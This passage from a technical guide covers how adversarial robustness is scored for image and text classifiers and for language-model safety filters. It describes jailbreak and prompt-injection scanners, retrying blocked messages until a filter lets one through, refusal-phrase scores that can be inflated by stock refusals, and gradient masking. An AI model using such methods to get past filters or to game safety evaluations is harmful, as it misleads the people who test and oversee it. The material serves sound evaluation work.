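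Their results include ResNet50, a widely used image network, and AlexNet, an older and less accurate one. In a white-box attack, the half-distortion was 0.10 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.19 for AlexNet. The formula then gives the following accuracies:

| Budget D | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 27% |

ResNet50 is more accurate at small budgets and AlexNet at large ones. A benchmark with a single budget could put either network first.

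Like the attack success rate, half-distortion does not include clean accuracy, so Maho and colleagues report clean accuracy alongside half-distortion. A ResNet50 trained on adversarial examples had a half-distortion of 2.56, about 25 times that of the ordinary version, but its clean accuracy was only 60.8%.

Distances are comparable only if they use the same scale. Most researchers measure changes after converting the image to the network's input range, which Maho and colleagues consider a mistake. A change of 0.1 is 10% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only 5% if they run from −1 to 1.

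### ART's empirical robustness

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source library that IBM started. Its "empirical robustness" score is also an average distance, defined in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) as

empirical robustness = (1/|I|) × Σ ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

The double bars stand for the norm, x′ is the altered input, and I is the set of inputs on which the attack succeeded. The score is the average size of a successful perturbation, relative to the size of the original input. If the attack succeeded on three images, changing them by 2%, 4% and 6%, the score is 0.04.

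The weakness of this score is that it leaves out failed attacks. If an attack flips a classifier's predictions for 90 of 100 images by changing each image by 5%, the classifier scores 0.05. If the attack flips only one of another classifier's predictions, with a change of 2%, that classifier scores 0.02 and looks less robust, although it withstood 99 of the 100 attacks. Holistic AI, which uses the same formula, says that a higher score means a more robust model but that the score is 0 if no prediction changed, so a classifier that withstands every attack gets the lowest possible score.

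The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation for *art.metrics* describes the score as equivalent to the minimal perturbation needed for a successful attack. That is roughly true for DeepFool, the source of the measure, but not for the fast gradient sign method with a fixed ε, where the score mainly reflects the ε the tester chose.

ART's formula also counts any change of label as a success, even when the perturbation changes a wrong label to the right one. Testers who use empirical robustness should report the attack success rate with it and leave out inputs that the classifier mislabeled before the attack.

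### CLEVER

All the scores so far depend on an attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed one that doesn't, called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an input's predicted class, while CLEVER estimates a lower bound.

The maximum rate at which the classifier's lead for its chosen label can shrink gives a lower bound on how far an attacker must move the input. Let g(x) be the score of the chosen label minus the score of another label j. If g can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the attacker must move the input by at least g(x)/L to make the two scores equal. For example, a lead of 3 and a maximum slope of 10 give a lower bound of 0.3.

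For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the calculation is exact. For the three-feature classifier in the previous section, the maximum slope is 3.5 under L∞ and √5.25 under L2. Dividing the score of 0.4 by these slopes gives 0.114 and 0.175, the same smallest changes found in that section.

In a neural network, the slope varies from place to place, so CLEVER needs the steepest slope anywhere within a radius R of the input:

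CLEVER score = min over labels j of min(g(x)/L, R)

Nobody can check the slope at every point, so Weng and colleagues estimate the maximum from random samples:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within R of the input, compute the slope at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a bell-like curve with a definite upper end.
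4. Use the upper end of the fitted curve as the estimate of L.

The last two steps rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. According to one of its theorems, if the maxima of large samples settle into a stable pattern, their distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because the slopes have a finite maximum, and it fitted the samples for nearly all images in statistical tests. The procedure takes 512,000 gradient computations for each wrong label, or about 4.6 million for a CIFAR-10 image, which has nine wrong labels.

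On most networks, the average CLEVER score was smaller than the average perturbation found by attacks, as a lower bound should be. For one CIFAR-10 network, the score was 0.072, compared with 0.195 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. But when the target was the most likely wrong label, another CIFAR-10 network had an average score of 0.599, while the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation was 0.262. On Inception-v3, a large image network, the score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label. In each of these cases, the attack found an adversarial example inside the region estimated to be safe. Weng and colleagues say the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small.

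Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argues that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gives an example where the estimate fails badly. The example rounds every pixel to one of a fixed number of levels before the image enters the network. This barely changes the image, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the output now changes only in sudden jumps, and the slope between them is zero. The random points CLEVER samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust.

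The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. The theory then applies, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will still almost certainly miss them. He adds that a similar failure can happen by accident because computers round all numbers, and CLEVER gives no warning when it does.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a later paper by CLEVER's developers, responds that the method avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients by using the network's raw scores, and that it samples so many points that it is likely to escape small flat regions. The paper accepts that a rounding step remains a concern because standard software can't compute its gradient. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow and says CLEVER has a soundness problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*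 (2026) still lists CLEVER as a way to estimate a network's maximum slope.

A CLEVER score can help spot a weak attack. If the score is far below the distance that an attack found, a better attack may exist. The score should not replace a proof of robustness. It is also a poor fit for text, because a distance between the numbers that represent each word doesn't correspond to any number of changed words.

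### Repeated attempts

Many content filters involve some randomness, particularly those built on language models, so the same message may be blocked once and delivered the next time. An attacker can exploit this by trying again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. A filter that stops 98% of attempts may therefore offer little protection if nobody limits the number of attempts.

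The formula fails when the tries are not independent. A filter without randomness gives the same answer to the same message every time, so 100 identical tries are no better than one. Messages can also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 2% might mean that 2% of messages always get through and the rest never do, so 100 tries still succeed for only 2% of messages. If half the messages have a 4% chance per try and the other half have none, 100 tries succeed for about 49% of messages. Attackers can do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and will do worse if the operator suspends their accounts after five failures.

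Measuring success over 100 tries directly is therefore safer than calculating it from single tries. Small samples make the calculation even less reliable. If a tester sees two successes in 100 single tries, the Wilson interval for p runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Even if the tries are independent, the chance of success over 100 tries could be anywhere from about 42% to 99.9%.

### Subtracting the filter's own inconsistency

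Randomness also affects the attack success rate, because some messages would have got through on a second try without being altered. To measure this, the tester resends each message that the filter caught at first, unchanged. If 12 of 200 get through, randomness alone produces a 6% success rate. If 50 of the 200 get through after being altered, the raw attack success rate is 25%, and the alterations account for about 19 percentage points of it.

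The unaltered messages must get as many tries as the altered ones. If an unaltered message has a 6% chance of getting through on each independent try, it has about a 46% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. An attack that gets half of the messages through in ten tries would then have added only about 4 percentage points.

This subtraction shows how much the attack contributed. Operators who want to know how many harmful messages will reach their users should use detection under attack without the subtraction, since a message that gets through by luck does the same harm.

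If a classifier is randomised, a tester can also mistake a lucky result for an effective alteration. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises attackers of such classifiers to look for inputs that keep working when the random choices change. A simple check is to send a successful message through the filter another 20 times.

### False alarms at the same threshold

A filter that blocks everything has perfect detection under attack, so the score is only meaningful together with the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks. Both figures have to come from the same decision threshold. For example, tightening filter A's threshold might raise its detection under attack from 57% to 80% but also raise its false alarm rate from 1% to 12%. If the filter handles 10,000 harmless emails a day, it would then block 1,200 of them instead of 100.

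To compare two filters fairly, the tester can set their thresholds so that both filters block the same share of ordinary messages, perhaps 1%, and then run the attacks. For classifiers that refuse to label suspicious inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* similarly suggests plotting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how correct rejections and false alarms change together as the threshold moves.

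The tester has to repeat the attack at each threshold. Most attacks stop as soon as a message gets through, so a slightly stricter filter would catch many of the altered messages. But an attacker facing that filter would have kept altering them.

Measuring the false alarm rate also requires a large sample of harmless messages, because even a low rate affects many people. If a filter blocks none of 200 ordinary emails, the Wilson interval for its false alarm rate still extends to 1.9%, or 190 emails a day if it handles 10,000 ordinary emails daily. If it blocks 20 out of 2,000, the interval is about 0.6% to 1.5%.

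## How automated testing tools arrive at their scores

Software tools can now do most of the attacking and counting described so far. The scores they produce depend on choices the tool's developers made, which the tester may never notice. Most tools follow the same steps:

1. Load the model, or connect to the service that runs it.
2. Choose the starting inputs.
3. Generate attacks on them.
4. Query the model with each attack.
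5. Judge whether each attempt succeeded.
6. Aggregate the judgments into a score.

A search repeats steps 3 to 5, using each result to guide the next attempt. Simpler tools send a prepared list of attacks and go through the steps once.

A testing tool can easily tell whether an attack on a classifier succeeded, since it only has to compare the label given to the changed input with the true one. A chatbot answers in free text, so the tool needs an evaluator, a component that decides whether each attack attempt succeeded. Any attempt the evaluator misjudges is counted incorrectly in the score.

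### Tools that count wrong labels

ART, the library behind the empirical robustness score, supplies attacks and defences as building blocks. The tester chooses an attack, uses it to alter a set of inputs, and calculates accuracy on the altered inputs. HEART, which extends ART, also covers object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image. The usual measure for these is mean average precision, which reflects how well the predicted boxes and labels match the true ones. An attack can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it or detect one that isn't there. A detector that misses a pedestrian could get a similar score to one that detects a nonexistent pedestrian, so HEART suggests additional measures for each type of error.

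For text, TextAttack builds an attack from the four parts described earlier. It reports the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, the attack success rate, the share of words changed and the number of queries.

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents RobTest, a toolkit meant to show developers more than whether one particular attack works. It tests a text classifier against eight kinds of change, including typing errors, lookalike characters, synonyms, and irrelevant text added at the end. It creates at least 100 altered versions of each text at each of several strengths. The tester can then count a text as correct only if the classifier gets every version right (the worst case), or calculate the average share of versions it gets right.

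Rule-based attacks use no information from the classifier, while score-based attacks use its confidence to find the words that most affect its prediction. The choice between them greatly affects RobTest's final scores, as the table shows for a single classifier with a clean accuracy of 95.3%.

| Attack | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 82.7 | 21.4 |
| Score-based | 63.8 | 49.8 |

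The score-based attack does more damage on average, but the rule-based attack produces the lower worst-case score. A likely reason is that score-based versions of a text all change the same few important words, while rule-based versions vary more, so at least one of them is more likely to fool the classifier.

Each final score is a weighted average over seven strengths of change, with half the weight on the weakest, a quarter on the next weakest, and so on. The worst-case score of 21.4 therefore mostly reflects the 35.5% of texts that survived the weakest rule-based changes. Only 0.4% survived the fourth-weakest. A setting called β controls the weights, and lowering it gives more weight to lightly altered texts. Chen and colleagues recommend lowering it in high-stakes uses to emphasise heavily altered texts, but their formula has the opposite effect.

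RobTest favours small changes because they are more likely to preserve the true label. When Chen and colleagues had people check the output of three kinds of attack, only 20% to 31.5% of the altered texts were valid.

Commercial tools also measure flipped labels. *Evasion*, Dreadnode's documentation for one such tool, describes minimum-distance attacks on inputs that the model labels correctly. The tool reports the size of the change, the number of words or features changed, and the number of queries. According to Dreadnode, a model has held up if flipping the label takes a visibly corrupted input or more queries than the operator allows. This interpretation is sensible, but each result covers only one input, so a tester needs many results to score a classifier.

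The distance is also hard to interpret without knowing the input's size and range of values. Dreadnode gives an L2 distance of 3.18 as an example of fooling a model with a small change. If the input were a 28-by-28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, that distance would be equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.11, which most people would notice.

### Scanners for language models

Scanners send a language model large numbers of prompts designed to make it misbehave. Two widely used open-source scanners are garak and PyRIT. Garak runs ready-made attacks sorted into categories such as requests for malicious code, while PyRIT can also automate attacks that take several messages. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) explains that both record the model's responses and pass them to an evaluator. Testers usually summarise the resulting judgments as an attack success rate.

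This rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, so it differs from the attack success rate for classifiers, which leaves out inputs the classifier got wrong before the attack. It can understate the share of requests an attacker could get answered. Suppose a scanner tries 100 forbidden requests in ten ways each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate is 5%. But if each of the 50 successes involves a different request, an attacker who tries all ten versions of each request gets answers to half the requests.

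IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) documents a similar test in watsonx.governance, a commercial product for monitoring AI systems. Its score runs in the opposite direction, so a higher value means the model refused more attacks. The table compares the tools.

| Tool | What it tests | Main result | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Mainly classifiers | Accuracy under attack; empirical robustness | Higher accuracy is better; high empirical robustness means successful attacks needed larger changes |
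| HEART | Image classifiers, object detectors | Accuracy or mean average precision, before and after the attack | More robust |
| TextAttack | Text classifiers and other language models | Attack success rate, words changed, queries | A high success rate means less robust; many words or queries mean a costlier attack |
| RobTest | Text classifiers | Score from 0 to 100 for each kind of change | More robust |
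| Dreadnode | Classifiers | Smallest change found, queries used | More robust on that input |
| garak | Language models | Attack success rate by category | Less robust |
| PyRIT | Language models | Judgment of each response, often summarised as an attack success rate | Less robust |
| watsonx.governance | Prompt templates | Refusal score from 0 to 1 | More attacks refused |

### IBM's refusal score

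The watsonx metric tests a prompt template, a set of instructions with one or more variables to fill in. For example, a template might tell a language model to summarise an email, with the email's text as the variable. The metric is available only through IBM's Python toolkit and supports only English.

The attacks include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions inserted into the text that a model processes. IBM sorts the attacks into three categories. Basic attacks are direct requests for an unwanted response. Intermediate attacks use ordinary language to prepare the model to follow the attacker's instructions. Advanced attacks require knowledge of how the model encodes text or access to internal resources.

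The evaluator checks each response against a list of phrases that models use when they refuse a request. Any response without a listed phrase counts against the template. The final score ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). IBM's documentation doesn't explain how the three categories combine. If they count equally, a score of 0.67 could mean that the model refused every basic and intermediate attack but no advanced ones.

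This method measures refusals, which makes the score hard to interpret for a classifier. IBM lists text classification among the supported tasks, so a template could, for example, be used to label emails as spam or ordinary mail. A spammer might hide an instruction in an email to make the model answer "ordinary mail". If the model still correctly answers "spam", this counts as a failure by IBM's description, because the answer contains no refusal. A template that makes the model refuse every email would score 1.0 but be useless as a filter.

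The score also varies between runs. IBM says the variation is slight and attributes it to sampling during the computation. Each evaluation needs at least 50 calls to the model per template variable. If a template has one variable and the model refuses 40 of 50 attacks, the score is 0.80, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. A rise from 0.80 to 0.86 after an edit to the template is therefore little evidence that the edit helped.

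### Whether the score is a lower bound

IBM says the scores are a lower bound on the model's actual robustness because the phrase list misses some safe responses. A model might ask a clarifying question, explain what is wrong with the request, or deflect it with unrelated information, and the evaluator would count each of these as a failure.

The list of refusal phrases can also count a successful attack as a refusal, because a model may apologise, say it can't help, and then provide what the attacker wanted anyway. Suppose the evaluator finds refusal phrases in 70 of 100 responses, for a score of 0.70. People who read all the responses find 12 safe ones that the list missed and 5 apparent refusals that gave the attacker the answer. The model withstood 77 attacks, so 0.70 is too low. If the list had missed 5 safe responses and accepted 12 false refusals, the true share would be 0.63 and the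 score would be too high.

A larger problem is that the score covers only the attacks in IBM's collection. A new attack could get past a template that withstood every old one. IBM acknowledges that its collection needs regular updates, which undermines the claim that the score is a lower bound. It is a lower bound only on the share of tested attacks that the model withstood, and only if false refusals don't outnumber the safe responses the list missed. For attackers who can choose any method, even a perfectly judged score would be an upper bound at best, as in tests of classifiers.

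Matching against a phrase list also gives higher scores to models that word their refusals in the expected way. An operator could raise a model's score by telling it to use standard phrases whenever it refuses, even if it refused no more attacks than before.

### How much the evaluator matters

Erez and colleagues, from Fujitsu's European research arm, measured how much evaluators disagree. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three language models (Mistral-Small, CommandA and GPT-5-mini), with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, which produced about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Two evaluators then judged the same pairs, so the models' behaviour couldn't explain any difference in their verdicts.

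One evaluator was garak's default for the category, usually a fixed rule such as a search for certain phrases. Rules make up 82% of garak's built-in evaluators. The other was the language model Grok-4.1, which received general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and in six of those they disagreed on more than half. They disagreed on 97% of responses in "Misleading", which tests whether a model supports false claims, but on 1.3% in "Continuation".

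To find out which evaluator was right more often, Erez and colleagues had a third judge, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 categories step by step without seeing the earlier verdicts. Grok-4.1 matched its verdicts 89% of the time and garak's defaults matched 72% of the time. Some categories differed much more:

| Garak category | Default evaluator agrees with GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.1 agrees with GPT-5.2 |
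|---|---|---|
| Misleading (false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (malicious code) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic (controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay (repeating training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP (an automated jailbreak search) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Garak's default evaluator for "Misleading" agrees with the judge only 2% of the time, far worse than a coin toss, so it probably uses a different definition of success. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both evaluators do badly, as they did in "Topic", the category's definition of success may be too vague.

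These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, another language model, which could share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes. As a check, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This supports using GPT-5.2 as a reference, but one author's labels are limited evidence, and in 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 wrongly counted the response as a successful attack.

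According to the paper's abstract, reported vulnerability scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. This figure should be read as an upper limit, because Erez and colleagues calculate the range for each category from the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements can cancel out. If two evaluators disagree on 20 of 100 responses and each counts 10 successes that the other rejects, they report the same success rate. Their rates differ by 20 points only if the same evaluator counts all 20 as successes.

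Replacing all of garak's default evaluators with Grok-4.1 would add $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14 to $15. Replacing only the few that benefited most raised overall agreement from 72% to 81.9% for an extra $0.15. Agreement peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements and then fell slightly, because the default evaluators did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories. A majority vote among three language models reached 88.1%, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone.

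### Scores without a search

Running many attacks is expensive, so some researchers try to predict the result from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, did this for image classifiers. They have an image generator create new images of known classes, run each image through the classifier once, and calculate

score for one image = √(π/2) × max(confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in another class, 0)

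The GREAT Score is the average of the scores for all the images. A correctly classified image scores about 1.25 times the gap between the classifier's confidence in the correct class and its confidence in the runner-up. If those confidences are 80% and 10%, the image scores 1.25 × 0.7, or about 0.88. A misclassified image scores 0.

Li and colleagues compared their method's rankings with AutoAttack's for 17 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, a larger image collection. They report that the rankings were highly aligned and that their method needed up to 2,000 times less computation on CIFAR-10. They also claim that the score is a certified lower bound on the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier.

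That claim can't hold for every classifier. As in the AutoAttack example, multiplying a network's raw scores by 100 makes it look far more certain without making it harder to fool. The confidence gap on nearly every correctly classified image moves close to 1, and the score for that image moves close to its maximum of 1.25. The supposed lower bound would then be too high for an ordinary network that much smaller changes can fool. Li and colleagues offer a calibrated version that uses adversarial examples from an attack to adjust how the network converts raw scores to confidence. This may improve the ranking, but it makes the method depend partly on attacks.

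For language models, *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) replaces the confidence gap with a margin in refusal scores on generated text. Li, Chen and Ho tested eight models on five dimensions, including safety and potential misuse, and describe their ranking as consistent with the attack-based ranking of TrustLLM, an existing benchmark. Their method was five to eight times faster than traditional evaluation. The abstract gives no correlation between the two rankings, and with only eight models, a few swapped places would matter. A nearly identical abstract for *GRE Score* appeared in the 2024 NeurIPS conference programme, so the evidence may not apply to current models.

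Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, provide stronger evidence for a simpler shortcut. They first built a compute-intensive reference test from six existing attacks that together produced 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. The attacker succeeded on a request if at least one candidate drew a response that two separate classifiers both judged harmful. They ran this test on 33 open models, making more than seven million attempts.

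The researchers then checked whether three tests that need little compute could predict the results. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged. Prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's answer. An embedding-space attack uses gradients to adjust the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which requires white-box access.

Direct prompting was the best way to rank models from different families. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the full test's ranking, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Kendall's τ, another measure of ranking agreement, was 0.83, which means direct prompting and the full test put about 91% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

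The full test took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on a powerful graphics processor, or about six days for all 300 requests on one model. Direct prompting took only about a second per request, and the embedding-space attack took about five.

However, direct prompting is a poor way to predict the success rate itself. Fewer than 5% of unaltered requests succeeded on most models, except those that nearly always failed the full test. A tester can therefore tell that one model is likely to be more robust than another, but not whether the stronger attacks would succeed 30% or 60% of the time. The embedding-space attack did better at this, with the paper reporting a linear correlation of up to 0.87. (The conference abstract by Beyer and colleagues gives slightly different figures, 0.86 for the linear correlation and 0.97 for the ranking.)

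Direct prompting also needs at least 50 requests to rank models better than the alternatives do. With fewer requests, a robust model often answers none of them, so the test can't distinguish it from other robust models. The number needed will probably grow as models improve.

Some of the agreement may come from shared errors, because the same two classifiers judged both the low-compute tests and the full one. If they often mistook one model's safe responses for harmful ones, that model would look weak on both. Beyer and colleagues also caution that they tested only six attacks and fairly small models, with fewer than about ten billion parameters. The shortcut could fail if developers trained models specifically to refuse the plain requests in the test, since the models might remain just as vulnerable to altered requests.

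### Auto-ART

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source tool that combines low-compute screening with ordinary attacks. The tool includes more than 50 attacks and screens a model before running the compute-intensive ones. Talluri, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author, and the results below come from his own tests.

The screening looks at how well a network separates classes internally. For each class, it averages the network's internal representations of unaltered inputs to find a centre. It then calculates the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), an idea that Talluri credits to Song and colleagues:

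RDI = (average distance between class centres − average distance of inputs from their own centre) / average distance between class centres

If the centres are 10 units apart on average and inputs lie 4 units from their own centre, the RDI is 0.6. Talluri treats values above 0.7 as high robustness and values below 0.2 as very low.

The reported Kendall's τ between the RDI and AutoAttack rankings of ten CIFAR-10 networks is 0.82, similar to the result for direct prompting. Ten networks is a small sample, and reportedly nobody has validated the RDI for language models, so a tester with a text filter can't assume that the RDI will work.

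The screening also checks for gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. It raises a warning if the average gradient is larger than 0.1, which is odd because masking often makes gradients vanish. Only two of the ten networks triggered the warning, and they were the two least robust, so the check may have picked out networks whose output changes steeply rather than networks with masking. Talluri reports in his abstract that the screening identifies masking in 92% of cases, but this means 11 of 12 test cases, and he chose the threshold to reach that rate on those same cases.

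Other headline figures don't match the details. The abstract gives 23.5 percentage points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness across several types of attack. In the results, that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 points is the gap between accuracy under the usual L∞ attacks and the worst case. The paper also reports that screening is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, based on 12 seconds against 360. Elsewhere it lists 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest network and 14.9 seconds for screening, which would make screening about 360 times faster. A full Auto-ART run on that network took 863 seconds, about a sixth of AutoAttack's time.

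Auto-ART can also combine its results into a single security score:

security score = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 × share of inputs with certified robustness

Because the formula averages over attacks, the score can hide a complete failure against one of them. Suppose a spam filter has 95% accuracy and no certified inputs. If it resists nine attacks completely but always fails against a tenth, it still scores 0.38 + 0.36 = 0.74.

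## Checking whether a high score is real

A classifier can score well under attack because it resists the attack or because the attack was weak. The attack may have taken too few steps, used the wrong step size, or optimized a loss that doesn't lead to wrong labels. Its code may contain a bug. The classifier may also make the gradient the attack needs unusable, or include a defence the attack isn't designed to overcome. Each of these problems raises the measured score without making the classifier harder to fool. Testers can catch many of them by running several attacks and comparing the results, because some patterns in the results can't occur if the attacks are working.

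### Attacks that stop too early

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classification, in the hope that compression discards the perturbation. One of their compression models, CRDR, can fill in realistic detail during reconstruction. The table shows how an image classifier's accuracy with this defence fell as PGD took more steps. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8.

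| PGD steps | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 4/255 | 36.10% | 23.30% | 20.84% | 19.94% | 19.22% |
| Budget 8/255 | 24.36% | 10.86% | 8.86% | 7.46% | 6.46% |

At the larger budget, CRDR scores almost four times as high in a ten-step test as in a 400-step test. Even the last doubling of the steps lowered the score by a full percentage point, so the 400-step score of 6.46% is probably still slightly too high. Räber and colleagues used ten steps in their main comparison of defences, which therefore overstates CRDR's robustness.

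Testers often treat an attack as finished when the loss stops rising, but the attack could also be stuck. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined what such signals show. Durgule trained a small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

| Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
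|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| With adversarial examples up to 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| With adversarial examples up to 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

During the attack, the average losses of the two adversarially trained networks followed similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the 60-percentage-point gap in the last column and concludes that loss curves don't reliably reveal robustness. However, he recorded the curves with changes of up to 0.1, a budget at which the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are unsurprising. The experiment is better evidence that an attack recorded at one budget reveals little about robustness at another.

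Durgule finds it more informative to record the attack step at which the classifier first mislabels each image. If many images first fail during the last few steps, a longer attack would probably fool more of them.

He also measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next, on a scale where 1 means no change. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained with input changes up to 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with input changes up to 0.2. The second network, whose gradient was less steady, had higher robust accuracy. It may really be more robust, but an unsteady gradient also makes PGD's search harder, and he tried no other kind of attack.

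### The same attack in different libraries

A suitable attack with sensible settings can still fail because of faults in its code. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in over 800 configurations and found faults that kept many of the implementations from reaching better solutions, or from running at all.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the benchmark works and what it found for 102 attacks on nine image networks. Attacks are hard to compare by number of steps, because some restart several times or tune their own settings as they run. The benchmark therefore counts every forward pass (computing the network's output) and every backward pass (computing the gradient), and gives all attacks the same total. It also keeps the best adversarial example each attack finds, whereas many libraries return the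 last one even if an earlier one was better.

The benchmark then rates each attack by its optimality. For each network, it plots accuracy against budget under every attack and builds a combined curve from the lowest accuracy at each budget. If attack A leaves 40% accuracy at a small budget and 30% at a large one, while attack B leaves 55% and 10%, the combined curve is at 40% for the small budget and 10% for the large one. The closer an attack's own curve lies to the combined curve, the higher its optimality, with 100% for a perfect match. The attack's overall rating is its average optimality across all the networks.

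APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, was one of the few attacks that consistently came close to the combined curve. But its optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in the AdvLib library and only 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Someone who tested a classifier with the weaker implementation would get a higher robust accuracy and could easily credit the classifier for it.

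A 100% rating would mean only that no other attack in the benchmark did better, not that the attack finds the smallest possible change. Testers can also check their own copy of an attack by running it on a public network with a known score. For example, AutoAttack should leave the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues with a robust accuracy of about 88.5%. If a tester gets 95% instead, their code or settings are wrong.

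### How rounding can hide a gradient

Rounding alone can cause gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. The three-feature classifier from the section on attacks, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), gives the malicious input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 0.4. With a budget of 0.15 per feature, one gradient step changed the input to (0.15, 0.35, 0.25), which fooled the classifier with a score of −0.125.

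Suppose the developer rounds every score to the nearest 0.1. Raising the first feature from 0.3 to 0.301 raises the unrounded score from 0.4 to 0.402, but the rounded score is still 0.4. Tiny changes to the other features don't change the rounded score either, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. Starting from a random point within the budget would fool the classifier only about once in 400 tries. The tester would conclude that the classifier withstood PGD, but (0.15, 0.35, 0.25) still fools it, because that input's score of −0.125 rounds to −0.1.

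An attacker who sees only the rounded scores can still recover the weights by changing one feature at a time, as long as the changes are large enough. For example, raising each feature in turn by 0.2 changes the score by 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, which are exactly 0.2 times the weights. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a similar flaw in a published defence. It took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm. These operations cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable. Once the researchers removed this step, their attack defeated the defence.

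### Zero gradients in ballot readers

Gradient masking can also occur in a network that has no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a bubble on a paper ballot is blank or marked. They chose common designs, not models from real vote-counting machines. They imagined an attacker who compromises a ballot printer and adds faint patterns that make a blank bubble count as a vote.

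Some of the networks were so confident that ordinary computer arithmetic rounded the probability of the other answer to zero. For one marked bubble, the network ResNet-20 gave raw scores of 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank". These imply a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ for "blank", which the computer rounded to zero, leaving exactly 1 for "marked". The gradient of cross-entropy depends on the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, which is also 1 for "marked" and 0 for "blank", so the gradient was zero. A similar image had raw scores of 18.516 and −18.059, which imply a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for "blank". That was large enough for the computer to store, so the gradient was not zero.

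Mahmood and colleagues overcame the problem by replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the two raw scores. This difference is a simplified form of AutoAttack's ratio, which needs at least three labels. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD with each loss. The first network trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other two also trained on borderline marks.

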